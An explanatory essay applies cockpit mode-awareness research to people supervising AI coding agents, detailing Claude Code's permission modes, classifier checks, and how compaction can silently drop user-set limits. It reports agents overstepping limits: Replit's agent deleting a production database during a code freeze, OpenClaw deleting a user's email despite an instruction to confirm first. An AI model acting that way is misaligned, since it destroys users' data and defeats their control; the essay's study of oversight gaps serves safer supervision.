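# What cockpit mode-awareness research can teach people who supervise AI agents

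## Cockpit modes, AI agents and the terms of the comparison

Mode awareness is a supervisor's knowledge of which mode an automated system is in, what the system is doing and what it will do next. The term comes from airline cockpit research. Starting in the late 1980s, specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) studied why experienced pilots lost track of automation that was working as designed. The researchers traced much of the trouble to gaps in pilots' understanding of the automation and to displays that did little to help them follow it.

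People who use AI agents now do work that resembles a pilot's. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to search files or run commands. The person sets a goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. How much of the cockpit research applies to agents depends on what they have in common with cockpit automation.

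### How an autoflight system works

An airliner's autoflight system has many settings between fully manual and fully automatic. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) outline how pilots work with the system's core, the Flight Management System. A panel in front of the pilots has knobs for four targets: airspeed, heading, altitude and vertical speed. To change the flight path, the pilot must both dial in a target and engage a mode, which determines what the computer does with the target. In Heading Select, the aircraft turns to the dialed heading and holds it; in Level Change, it climbs or descends to the dialed altitude. Some of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods observed in a simulator entered a new target without engaging a mode for it. A human copilot would have understood the request, but the aircraft carried on as before, which surprised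 the pilots.

For longer stretches, the pilot types a whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a keyboard unit and engages two navigation modes, one lateral and one vertical. The flight computer then follows the targets in sequence without further input. This suits cruise, where plans rarely change. Near an airport, where controllers give new instructions at short notice, pilots often return to the simpler modes on the panel.

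Because so many combinations are possible, the pilot needs the mode annunciator, a strip on the main flight display that shows the current one. It lists the modes that govern pitch, roll and thrust, and any armed modes, which will take over once some condition is met. The strip matters most because modes also change without anybody pressing a button. For example, the system changes mode when the aircraft levels off at its target altitude. Other changes keep the aircraft within safe limits when a pilot's input would take it outside them. A change that the supervisor did not directly order is called an uncommanded transition.

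### From mode error to mode awareness

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it treats an input or what it does on its own. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right if the machine had been in the mode the person thought it was in. Psychologists first described the error in simple devices such as word processors. If a typist believes the program is inserting text when it is overwriting, they type a correct sentence but destroy the one that was there. This happens only when the person has lost track of the mode and the same keystroke has different effects in different modes.

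A word processor does nothing until somebody presses a key, so a wrong belief about its mode is harmless until the person acts on it, and the result usually shows at once. Sarter and Woods argue that both protections weaken as machines become more autonomous. A flight management system can control an aircraft from takeoff through landing, and a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. In the older cases, people made errors of commission, or wrong acts. Automation that runs by itself adds errors of omission, in which the person fails to intervene because nothing seems to call for it.

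The task became harder still as designers added modes, spread mode indications over several displays, and let modes interact. Two pilots can both enter instructions, so each has to keep track of the other's inputs as well as the machine. These developments led Sarter and Woods to extend the old idea of mode error into mode awareness, which includes anticipation. In a quiet phase of flight, a pilot glances at the annunciator only when a change is due, and so has to know roughly when that will be. The pilot relies on a mental model, a working idea of the system that is good enough to predict its behavior.

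An automation surprise occurs when the prediction fails and an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect. In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots by the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, which Sarter and Woods cite, about 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 percent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots and got broadly similar answers, but only 135 of the 887 pilots they approached replied, and those with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply.

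They also asked for the stories, and one shows why knowing the name of the mode is not enough. A crew had engaged the autopilot, the autothrottle and vertical navigation, and expected the aircraft to begin its descent at the point marked on the display, but it flew past that point at the same height. Earlier in the flight a controller had told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they had never changed the cruise altitude stored in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and to regain its planned path the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed up to its limit.

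The crew had the mode they wanted but lacked answers to the questions that Wiener considered the most common on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, about how the crew had got into that mode, and a version of it became the title of their best-known article, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). An annunciator shows only part of what the automation is doing. Pilots have to work out the rest from their mental model and their memory of what everyone has entered so far. In the missed descent, the decisive factor was an entry that nobody had made.

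### The three layers of an agent

Wiener's questions apply to an AI agent as worded, but what "it" refers to is less clear. An agent has at least three layers, and any of them may explain "why is it doing that".

The layer nearest the user is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tools and enforces permissions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in the documentation of its coding agent, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the model the instruction, some background about the project and a description of the available tools, all as text. The model may reply with a request to open a file or run a command. The harness checks the request against its permission settings, then carries it out, refuses it or asks the user. It adds the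 result to the text and sends it all back to the model. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle, which repeats until the task is finished.

A model's context is the text available to it at any moment. The harness largely controls what goes into the context, and it also holds the permission mode, the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking. Permission modes closely resemble cockpit modes. The same command from the same model runs immediately under one permission mode and waits for approval under another, so a user who is mistaken about the setting can make a mode error in the full sense of the term.

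A harness and a model are separable products. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* presents the harness of its coding agent, Codex, as the core loop and execution logic beneath several Codex products. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that the command-line version can also run with different models, because it communicates with them through a common interface. The user can therefore see the same window while a different model produces the answers.

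The provider's service sits between the harness and the model. It is the software on the provider's computers that receives each request and selects the model and configuration that will answer it. The configuration includes such things as the model's version and how much reasoning it may do before it replies. Users see little of this layer. The cockpit had a modest counterpart. While Sarter and Woods were running their survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of its flight management software. The versions required different formats for some entries, and pilots sent in 54 reports of data entry problems, most often because the computer had rejected an entry that would have been valid in another version. Nothing on the keyboard showed which format was needed.

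The last layer is the learned model itself. Engineers wrote the harness and the provider's service as ordinary software. They chose the settings and can list them, log every change and show the current value on a screen. Parts of the service may consult a learned model, for example to sort requests, but those parts still choose among options that somebody specified. The central model's behavior, by contrast, came from training on data and is stored in a very large set of numbers, and no designer drew up a list of its modes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that nobody can list in advance all of an agent's action sequences and failures, because its makers want it to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions.

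So a cockpit finding about hidden settings may apply almost unchanged to a harness and have no clear meaning for the model inside it. Evidence from deployed agents also supports treating the harness and the model separately. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 695 publicly documented incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. What users could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the agent did between points of human involvement, which depended on how someone had set it up.

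### Earlier lessons from aviation

Others have used the cockpit as a guide to AI, mostly with a different problem in mind. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" and draw four lessons. People are poor at watching for rare events; in a classic study, even highly motivated subjects could not stay attentive for much more than half an hour. People who have been out of the loop struggle to take over in an emergency. Their skills decline when the machine does the work, and they trust its output too readily. Sellen and Horvitz want AI systems to keep the human engaged and in charge, and to be intelligible enough that a person can tell when to intervene.

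Most of this evidence comes from aircraft, cars and laboratory tasks, and Sellen and Horvitz describe two of their conclusions about AI as extrapolations. None of their four lessons is about modes. The lesson about taking over comes closest, since it mentions pilots who did not understand what the autopilot was doing or were not properly alerted to it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. It compares Tesla's driver assistance, two U.S. military air-defense systems, and the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. Airbus builds in hard limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but give way if the pilot insists. The paper finds that either approach can be safe when the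 maker applies it consistently and explains it to the crew, and that both have failed. Boeing added software to the 737 Max to help prevent stalls but did not communicate the change well to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes. American investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed when it classified the hazard. The paper concludes that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

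Three cases are enough to establish that limited conclusion. But over-reliance and mode error are different failures and call for different remedies. A pilot may distrust the automation and still be wrong about which mode it is in, so telling users to be more skeptical does not help someone who has misread a setting.

David Woods, who wrote the mode-awareness papers with Nadine Sarter, has more recently turned to AI agents. In his slides for a seminar in Norway, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), he cites a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in which changes to the automation's configuration could be hidden from crews or poorly communicated to them. He treats this as a warning for anyone who designs networks of software agents. The eighteen cases are all about aircraft, however, and he applies them to language models because he judges the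 coordination problems to be alike. He may well be right, but the comparison needs to be checked for each mechanism.

### Three conditions for carrying a finding over

A cockpit finding can hold for agents in a strong or a weak sense, and three conditions separate the two.

Pilots make mode errors because the same input has different effects in different states of the system, so the finding applies to an agent only where some part of the agent has such states. The permission settings of a harness have them, but whether the learned model does is disputed, so it matters whether a claim is about the harness or the model.

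Pilots and users of AI agents also differ in training. The 737 pilots surveyed by Sarter and Woods had trained for the aircraft they flew and averaged more than 7,700 hours of flying. Wang and colleagues note that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas agents take open-ended tasks, in everyday language, from anyone. A coding agent can often be paused while its user thinks, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in midair. There isn't always time to pause, though. In one incident in the same collection, an agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Lack of training should make an agent's user worse than a pilot at keeping track of the automation, but the chance to pause should make the task easier.

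Finally, someone needs to have measured the effect in people who work with agents. A good analogy can justify running that experiment but cannot replace it. Incident collections are stronger evidence than an analogy and weaker evidence than an experiment. Wang and colleagues count 38 cases of what they call limited visibility, in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or planned to do next. This closely resembles a loss of mode awareness and shows that such failures happen outside the cockpit. It does not show how often, since the collection contains only incidents that reached the public record, and the researchers decline to draw conclusions about frequency from their counts.

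If the machine condition and the demand on the person both match those in the cockpit, but nobody has measured the effect with AI agents, the cockpit result is a well-founded prediction. If people measurably lose track of agents but the machine condition is different, the effect is real but its cause may be new, so a remedy designed for the cockpit could fail to address it.

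## Modes the supervisor does not notice or misreads

A supervisor can lose track of the mode of even simple automation if a control does different things in different modes and the cue to the current mode is easy to miss. In *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995) put misidentifying the current mode first among three sources of mode trouble, ahead of not understanding how a mode behaves and not foreseeing what the next change will do. They also point out that a complex system has several subsystems, each with its own modes, so its state at any moment is a combination of modes. A person can read one of them correctly and still be wrong about the system as a whole.

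### One number, two kinds of descent

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside near Mont Sainte-Odile, France, on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. An A320 crew set a descent by dialing a number into the autopilot's control panel, and a push-button determined whether that number meant an angle or a vertical speed. The panel showed only the first two digits of a vertical speed. A crew that wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees, or around 1,000 feet a minute at approach speeds, could enter "33" in the wrong mode and order a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the inquiry never settled how the extreme descent began. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* reports that two hypotheses remained. The investigators thought it quite probable that the crew had misunderstood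 the vertical mode or set a wrong value, and very improbable that the panel had malfunctioned.

The French Commission of Investigation published its findings in the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Neither pilot knew the A320 well. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot had 61. The commission wanted airlines to teach crews adequate procedures. It also wanted the panel to show both kinds of value in unambiguous units, and the main flight display to repeat the target so that pilots could check what they had ordered on the same display where they watched the result. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speeds with four digits.

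### Looking at the annunciator without taking it in

Clearer labels help only if pilots read them. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested whether pilots do in a 2007 study. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two U.S. airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each made an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. They used real airline checklists and took instructions from a controller in another location, and an experimenter acted as the second pilot. The researchers built difficulties into the flight, such as a late change of runway, a new cruise altitude and several false mode annunciations.

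Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that the pilots spent 31 percent of the time looking at the main flight display and 25 percent looking at the map. They spent 2.5 percent on the mode annunciations, with an average glance of 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

Those numbers alone do not prove neglect. An annunciation is a few letters long and changes only occasionally, so a pilot may need only an occasional short glance, and Sarter suggests that the glances may be brief because the labels are easy to read. The false annunciations are better evidence. Three times during the flight, the display showed a mode that was wrong for the situation. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that anything was wrong. This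 evidence is also open to doubt, because the aircraft kept behaving normally, and a pilot who saw the odd label and dismissed it would have looked much like one who never noticed it.

The change of cruise altitude was a fairer test because it had real consequences. When the pilot typed in the new altitude, the vertical navigation system switched to a submode labeled VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft does not start its descent automatically. To restore the automatic descent, the pilot had to return the system to another submode, VNAV PTH. Only four of the 20 pilots did so in time, according to Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the submode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised. Mumaw and Billman leave open whether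 the nine missed which submode was active or read the label correctly but did not know what it implied. The two possibilities call for different remedies, since a more prominent label would do little for a pilot who had already read it.

Other experiments in Sarter's review are consistent with this. Björklund and colleagues (2006) had twelve professional pilots fly from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator and counted 418 mode changes. The pilots never checked about 40 percent of them on the annunciator. They checked changes they had ordered themselves no more reliably than changes the automation had made. Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked them what their instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well, but they could say only whether a mode was engaged, not which one.

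Boeing's displays briefly show a green box around a new mode to make the change stand out, but Boeing's researchers still found that 30 to 40 percent of mode changes went undetected, according to AeroSafety World (2008). They also put the number of modes on a typical airliner at about 25.

Pilots mostly watch the aircraft's speed, height and attitude, and infer from these that the automation is in the right mode. This works when a wrong mode soon produces wrong behavior, but it fails in cruise. There, an aircraft in VNAV ALT and one in VNAV PTH both hold their height, and the instruments look the same until the descent should begin.

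### Permission modes in a coding agent

Users of the coding agent Claude Code also have to keep track of its current mode. In late 2026, Anthropic's documentation, which then covered releases up to version 2.1.311, listed six permission modes. In a terminal, a status bar shows a short label for the current mode, preceded by a pause symbol or a double arrow.

| Mode | Status-bar label | Symbol | What the agent does |
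|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | manual mode on | pause | Asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | accept edits on | double arrow | Edits files in the working directory without asking, and runs common file commands there, including deletions |
| Plan | plan mode on | pause | Explores and proposes a plan; normally cannot edit until the user approves it |
| Auto | auto mode on | double arrow | Works without routine questions while a second model, the classifier, reviews riskier actions |
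| Don't ask | don't ask on | double arrow | Refuses any action that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Bypass permissions | bypass permissions on | double arrow | Runs nearly everything immediately, without checks |

Some of these labels are easy to misread. When the label is "don't ask on", the agent refuses any action it would otherwise ask about, because the mode is meant for automated jobs in which nobody is there to answer. A supervisor could easily take the label to mean that the agent will go ahead without asking, which is roughly what bypass permissions does. Both labels have a double arrow in front of them, so the symbol doesn't help tell the modes apart.

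Supervisors can also misread a settings file. The value for Manual mode there is "default", but since version 2.1.283 interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode unless something else determines the mode. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode, the product still asked before every file write and shell command, and users had to enable the new mode before they could switch to it. Someone who learned the tool then may open a session today and wait for questions that never come, although Claude Code does show a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode under the new default.

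The user changes modes by pressing Shift+Tab, which steps through them in a fixed order. The effect of each press depends on the current mode and, in one case, on what else is on the screen.

| State when the user presses Shift+Tab | Result |
|---|---|
| Manual | Switches to accept edits |
| Accept edits | Switches to plan |
| Plan, with no approval prompt open | Leaves plan mode: for bypass permissions if the user has enabled it, otherwise for auto if available, otherwise for Manual |
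| Plan, with a finished plan awaiting approval | Approves the plan, and the agent starts editing |
| Bypass permissions | Switches to auto if available, otherwise to Manual |
| Auto | Switches to Manual |

Don't ask is missing from the table because Shift+Tab never leads to it; the user has to choose it at startup.

The two rows for plan mode show how a user could make a mode error. Suppose a user watches the agent explore, decides the plan is heading in the wrong direction and presses Shift+Tab to leave plan mode. If the agent has just finished the plan and the approval prompt has opened, the same keys approve the plan. To leave without approving it, the user has to press Escape first. The prompt is much easier to notice than a line in a status bar, so most people will probably see it. But it appears when the agent finishes the plan, which may be a moment after the user has started to act.

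The detour through bypass permissions is also risky because a user can stop there by mistake. Users can start Claude Code with an option that makes this mode available without activating it. If auto mode is available too, anyone switching from plan mode to auto mode passes through bypass first. A user who presses one time too few turns off the checks instead of having a second model perform them. Anthropic has added some protections. The mode is available only if the user enabled it when starting the session, a warning appears the first time a user enables it, and a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, still prompt the user by default. But once the user has accepted the warning, later sessions normally skip the warning.

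As in the cockpit, the user cannot always tell the mode from the automation's behavior. While the agent is only reading project files, Manual mode looks much like bypass permissions, because the agent doesn't ask before reading files in either. The difference appears at the first risky command, when the agent stops and asks only in Manual mode. A user who wrongly believes the session is in Manual mode takes the lack of a question to mean that nothing risky has come up, and so makes an error of omission. The opposite mistake is less harmful. Someone who leaves a task running in what they think is auto mode comes back to find the agent waiting for an answer.

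Documentation cannot show how often users of coding agents get the permission mode wrong. To measure that, a researcher could interrupt users at random moments, hide the status bar and ask them to name the mode, much as Diez and colleagues questioned their pilots in the 747 study. The experiment would be fairly easy because the harness already records which mode it is in. Without such data, the 747 results suggest that users will make errors, but not how often. A user has only one label to read, while a pilot has several, but the user usually has no training in checking it.

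### An instruction taken for a setting

In a terminal session where bypass permissions is available, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks. The model still receives the instruction to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file, the edit goes through without asking the user. In the chat panel of Anthropic's extension for the code editor VS Code, the blocks still apply. The documentation gives only one label for plan mode, "plan mode on", so a user can read the label correctly and still be wrong about whether the harness will block an edit.

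The two kinds of session differ in whether plan mode is an enforced setting or only an instruction. The harness checks an enforced setting before each action and blocks any action that violates it, whatever the model outputs. An instruction is text in the model's context. The model will usually follow it, but if it doesn't, no other part of the system will block the action.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the application's production database anyway. Lemkin complained that users had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.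 He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases and was working on a mode for planning and chat only.

Whether Lemkin made a mode error depends on what he believed. If he thought the freeze was a setting, the case fits the definition well, since leaving the agent connected to live data would have been reasonable in a system that really was frozen. If he knew it was only a request, the model failed to follow an instruction, and no mode display would have helped him. Users can easily start to mistake such a request for a setting, because they can type "the code is frozen" into a chat window like any other sentence, and the agent can agree to a freeze that no software enforces.

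In Claude Code, the effect of an instruction such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes to the shared repository, depends on the permission mode. In auto mode, the classifier treats it as a reason to block any attempt to push. Bypass permissions mode has no classifier, so the instruction works only if the main model follows it. The classifier also gives less weight to permission than to prohibition. Writing "you can force-push" does not lift a block, because the user must also name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch that the agent would overwrite.

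Even in auto mode, a boundary the user states in the conversation can stop applying. The classifier rereads the conversation before each check to find such boundaries, but when the conversation grows long, compaction may remove the message that contained one. To guarantee that a boundary holds, Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule, which the harness applies in every permission mode, including bypass permissions.

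A deny rule blocks only the commands the user has written into it. "Don't push" is easy to write as a rule, but a code freeze is harder because many commands can change a file or a database, and the user would have to think of them all. Replit's separation of databases avoids this problem for live data. If the agent can access only a development copy, no command it runs can change the production database, whatever the user believes about the mode.

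## Changes of mode that nobody ordered

Even after a user reads the status bar correctly, the automation may change mode by itself and leave the user's knowledge out of date. When Sarter and Woods surveyed 737-300 pilots, they received 28 reports of surprise at mode changes the pilots had not commanded. They also watched ten crews train for the same aircraft in a simulator. By the later sessions the crews had mastered the basic operations, but keeping track of these changes was still one of their most frequent problems.

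Mode changes that nobody ordered have four causes. Some are side effects of something the supervisor did for another purpose. Some happen when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching its target altitude. Others happen because the supervisor's instructions would take the system past a protective limit. And sometimes the manufacturer has changed the automation, so it now behaves differently. A supervisor who knows the rules can in principle predict the first three kinds, because those rules exist before the flight or session begins, but nobody outside the company can predict a manufacturer's change until the company announces it.

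### Side effects of the supervisor's own input

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while trying to land at San Francisco airport, and three passengers died. The autothrottle, which normally moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen airspeed, had stopped doing so during the approach. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. The pilot selected a mode that flies to the altitude set on the panel, but that altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode labeled HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

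Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed the change. At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, which was correct for the approach, but it was falling rapidly and the engines were still at idle. The crew became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet. They didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

HOLD exists for the pilot's convenience. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that in older aircraft a pilot had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust thrust temporarily. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects the movement of the levers and releases control. The crew's only notice of the change was the green HOLD label in front of each pilot.

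A second side effect nearly saved the aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same time. Flight directors display steering guidance, and their switches have no obvious connection with airspeed. An informal practice at the airline was to turn both switches off and then turn one back on. The instructor followed this practice loosely, and the switches were never off together, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

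Asiana and the investigators disagreed about how much of this to blame on the design. The airline, which had an obvious interest in blaming it, called the low-speed warning inadequate and argued that inconsistent automation logic had disabled the aircraft's minimum-speed protection (AIN, 2014). The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes. But it also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot and the inadequate description of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Board member Robert Sumwalt said that a reader could work out the behavior from the documentation but that it "wasn't clearly presented to this pilot," according to AOPA, the U.S. pilots' association. The pilot told investigators of being "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far.

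The NTSB found that the pilot misunderstood what happens when the autothrottle goes to HOLD during this kind of descent, so a more conspicuous label might not have been enough.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how a side effect can depend on timing. Sarter and Woods describe three ways to engage the aircraft's open descent mode, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores altitude restrictions programmed earlier. Two involve pulling a knob. The third is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is leveling off at the previous one. Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of its earlier target, and so had no reason to expect that selecting a new altitude would also change the mode. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered that the aircraft was in open descent.

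Claude Code also has inputs that do two things at once, but their labels usually mention both. A user who approves a finished plan also chooses the permission mode for the work that follows. In a session started with bypass permissions enabled, one of the answers is "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session." When the agent asks about a single shell command, one answer may both approve the command and move the whole session to auto mode. The user learns of the change when choosing, which is much better notice than the Asiana crew had.

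Switching Claude Code from auto mode to Manual can reduce oversight of some commands. A user can write an allow rule to approve certain commands in advance, such as every command that starts Python. That rule would let the agent run almost any code, so Claude Code suspends it in auto mode and sends those commands to the classifier. When the user leaves auto mode, the rule applies again. If a user becomes uneasy and switches to Manual to check each command personally, Python commands that the classifier had been reviewing will run without any review.

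This follows from the documented rules rather than from a reported incident, but the conditions for it are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and broad rules of this kind were widespread.

### Conditions that come true

Many uncommanded transitions do what the supervisor wanted. A pilot would be alarmed if the autopilot did not level off at the target altitude. But a transition the supervisor misses can cause trouble later, because it changes what the next input will do. On the 737-300, a pilot who wants to climb again after leveling off has to select a new altitude and also re-engage a climb mode. Sarter and Woods found that trainees had difficulty keeping track of this.

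In an agent's harness, the conditions that change the mode mostly concern what is available. If a user selects auto mode but the session cannot use it, Claude Code starts in Manual. A settings file may have turned auto mode off, the chosen model may not support it, or Anthropic may have temporarily switched it off on its servers. Once Anthropic's servers refuse auto mode, it stays unavailable for the rest of the session, even if the service recovers. Anthropic's documentation shows that users find out about such changes in different ways.

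| Condition | Effect on the session | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode is selected but unavailable at the start | Starts in Manual | The Manual label in the status bar |
| An administrator turns auto mode off during a session | Leaves auto mode | A message that settings have disabled auto mode |
| The organization uses the configuration for U.S. health-privacy law, and nothing else selects a mode | Starts in Manual | A line of text in the terminal; no notice in the VS Code extension |
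| The user changes modes while the classifier is still checking an action | Discards a verdict that the new mode would not have requested | A request for approval, or a refusal in don't ask mode |

Before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended, even if an administrator turned the mode off for the whole organization. The administrator, rather than the person at the keyboard, could therefore be wrong about which mode a running session was in.

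Most of these fallbacks go from auto to Manual, so a user who misses one will usually get an unexpected question, which slows the work but seldom causes damage. Losing an instruction through compaction is more dangerous because it can remove a restriction without changing the permission mode.

Suppose a user in auto mode writes "don't push." Compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, can remove that message. The classifier's ordinary rules then apply, and by default they allow the agent to push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including main. They block some pushes, such as those containing secrets, but not a routine push of unfinished work.

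This is a transition under the definition of a mode, because the same command from the agent fails before compaction and succeeds after it. The length of the conversation triggers the change, though no one chose length as a signal for anything. The status bar reads "auto mode on" throughout because it shows the permission mode, not the boundaries the user has added in conversation. Anthropic warns users in its documentation that a boundary can disappear, but that warning doesn't alert them when one does.

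A widely discussed case from February 2026 seems to fit this pattern. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She said her large inbox had triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her explanation is plausible, but it is her own reconstruction. A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context, and the two failures look the same from the outside. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to see the exact text in the model's context when it began deleting.

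### Limits that protect the system

In the 737-300's vertical speed mode, the autopilot climbs or descends at the rate the pilot has selected. If the pilot selects too steep a climb, the aircraft loses airspeed. Once the speed leaves its target range, the system reverts to level change mode, which gives up the selected rate and uses the aircraft's pitch to bring the speed back. The rate of climb or descent can then change dramatically, even though nobody in the cockpit has touched anything. Most of the 28 reports that Sarter and Woods collected concerned this reversion.

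The annunciator shows the new mode, but the pilots' reports suggested that such changes were hard to follow on the displays of the time. Few pilots would want an autopilot that held the selected rate until the aircraft stalled, so the complaint is about how the system announces the change, not about the limit itself. The crew also has to understand the change at a difficult moment, because the system reverts only after the speed has gone wrong.

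Auto mode in Claude Code pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, and the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. The user gets a notification of each blocked action and can find it in a list and approve it for another try. Unlike the aircraft, which keeps flying in its new mode, the agent waits for an answer before it carries out the pending action, so a user who doesn't notice the switch right away loses some time.

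The return to auto mode, which happens when the user approves the action, is easier to misread. A user who thought the question meant the session was now in Manual would expect to be asked about the next risky command too. Instead the classifier decides, and the user isn't notified if it allows the command. The approval changed the mode as a side effect, much as entering the new altitude did at Bangalore. The consequences are milder here because the classifier still checks commands.

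The count of twenty can also puzzle a user because it runs for the whole session. A fallback late in the day may result from unrelated blocks that began hours earlier. The user cannot change either threshold. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as when it does not recognize an internal server. The question that interrupts the user is therefore more often a sign of missing configuration than of a dangerous agent.

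In an interactive session, the harness hands control to a person when the number of blocks reaches a threshold. The same thresholds apply in a run with no person or other program to give approvals, but there the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its task. Whoever reads the results later may find the task only partly done.

### Changes by the manufacturer

The Boeing 737 Max is the best-known case of a manufacturer adding automatic behavior without telling the people who had to supervise it. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024, Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making) examines the aircraft's two crashes. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS could stop after ten seconds, but as long as the reading stayed high, it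 started again five seconds later.

In each accident, the sensor was wrong and the aircraft's attitude had been normal. Before the first one, Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, pilots did not know that MCAS existed because Boeing had not described it by name in manuals or training. They therefore could not consider whether MCAS was the active mode.

After that crash, pilots received a procedure for regaining control by turning the stabilizer trim wheel by hand. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in 2019, the dive that MCAS had commanded made the aircraft so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel against the aerodynamic forces on the tail. The remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS. The second crew knew much more than the first but still had no usable way to stop the automation.

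Dekker and Woods describe this combination as strong, silent and wrong. Automation is strong if it has the authority to take control, silent if it gives its supervisors little information about what it is doing, and wrong if its actions suit its internal picture of the situation but not the real one. They trace the last idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. In their account, MCAS did what its designers had specified, so many people could claim that the automation had not failed. They reply that this claim defines the system too narrowly, because it leaves out the sensor, the warnings and the crew.

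Each time MCAS activated, it was responding protectively to a condition that had been falsely detected. The case counts as a manufacturer's change because Boeing had added the rule behind that response without telling crews. Pilots therefore could not study it in advance, as they can with an automatic reversion that is in the manual.

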